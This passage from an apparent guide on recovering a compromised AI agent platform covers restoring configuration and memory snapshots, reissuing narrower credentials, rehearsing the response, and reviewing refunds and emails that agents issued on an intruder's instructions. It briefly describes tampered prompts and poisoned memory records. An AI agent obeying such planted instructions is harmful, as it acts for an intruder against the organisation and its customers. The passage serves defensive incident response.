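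5. **Restore the configuration.** Start from an approved copy made before the intrusion, and compare it with the live settings to see what the intruder changed. This covers prompts, tools, approval rules and the destinations of logs.
6. **Restore the memory.** Load a snapshot from before the intrusion, then add later records only if their provenance is clear and they don't derive from suspect ones.
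7. **Issue new credentials.** Give each one fewer permissions than before where possible, and reconnect the tools one at a time, leaving privileged tools until last.

Choosing the date for steps 5 and 6 is often the hardest part, because the first alert may come months after the first intrusion, as it did for Ray. If IT can't date the intrusion from the logs, the safest snapshot is one from before the interface became reachable. For the wholesaler, that is before last winter, and the assistant would lose most of a year's notes. IT might reasonably keep the later records in a separate store that staff can search but agents can't.

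Cancelling all the credentials also stops the work that depends on them. The wholesaler's clerks would have to look up orders and issue refunds by hand for a day or two, so somebody should check beforehand that they still know how. The agencies advise organisations to test their response to a compromised agent before they need it. A rehearsal would also show whether the snapshots load and whether anyone knows where all the keys are.

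Rebuilding the platform doesn't undo what the agents did while it was compromised. Staff still have to review the refunds, emails and account changes from that period and correct any that came from the intruder's instructions.
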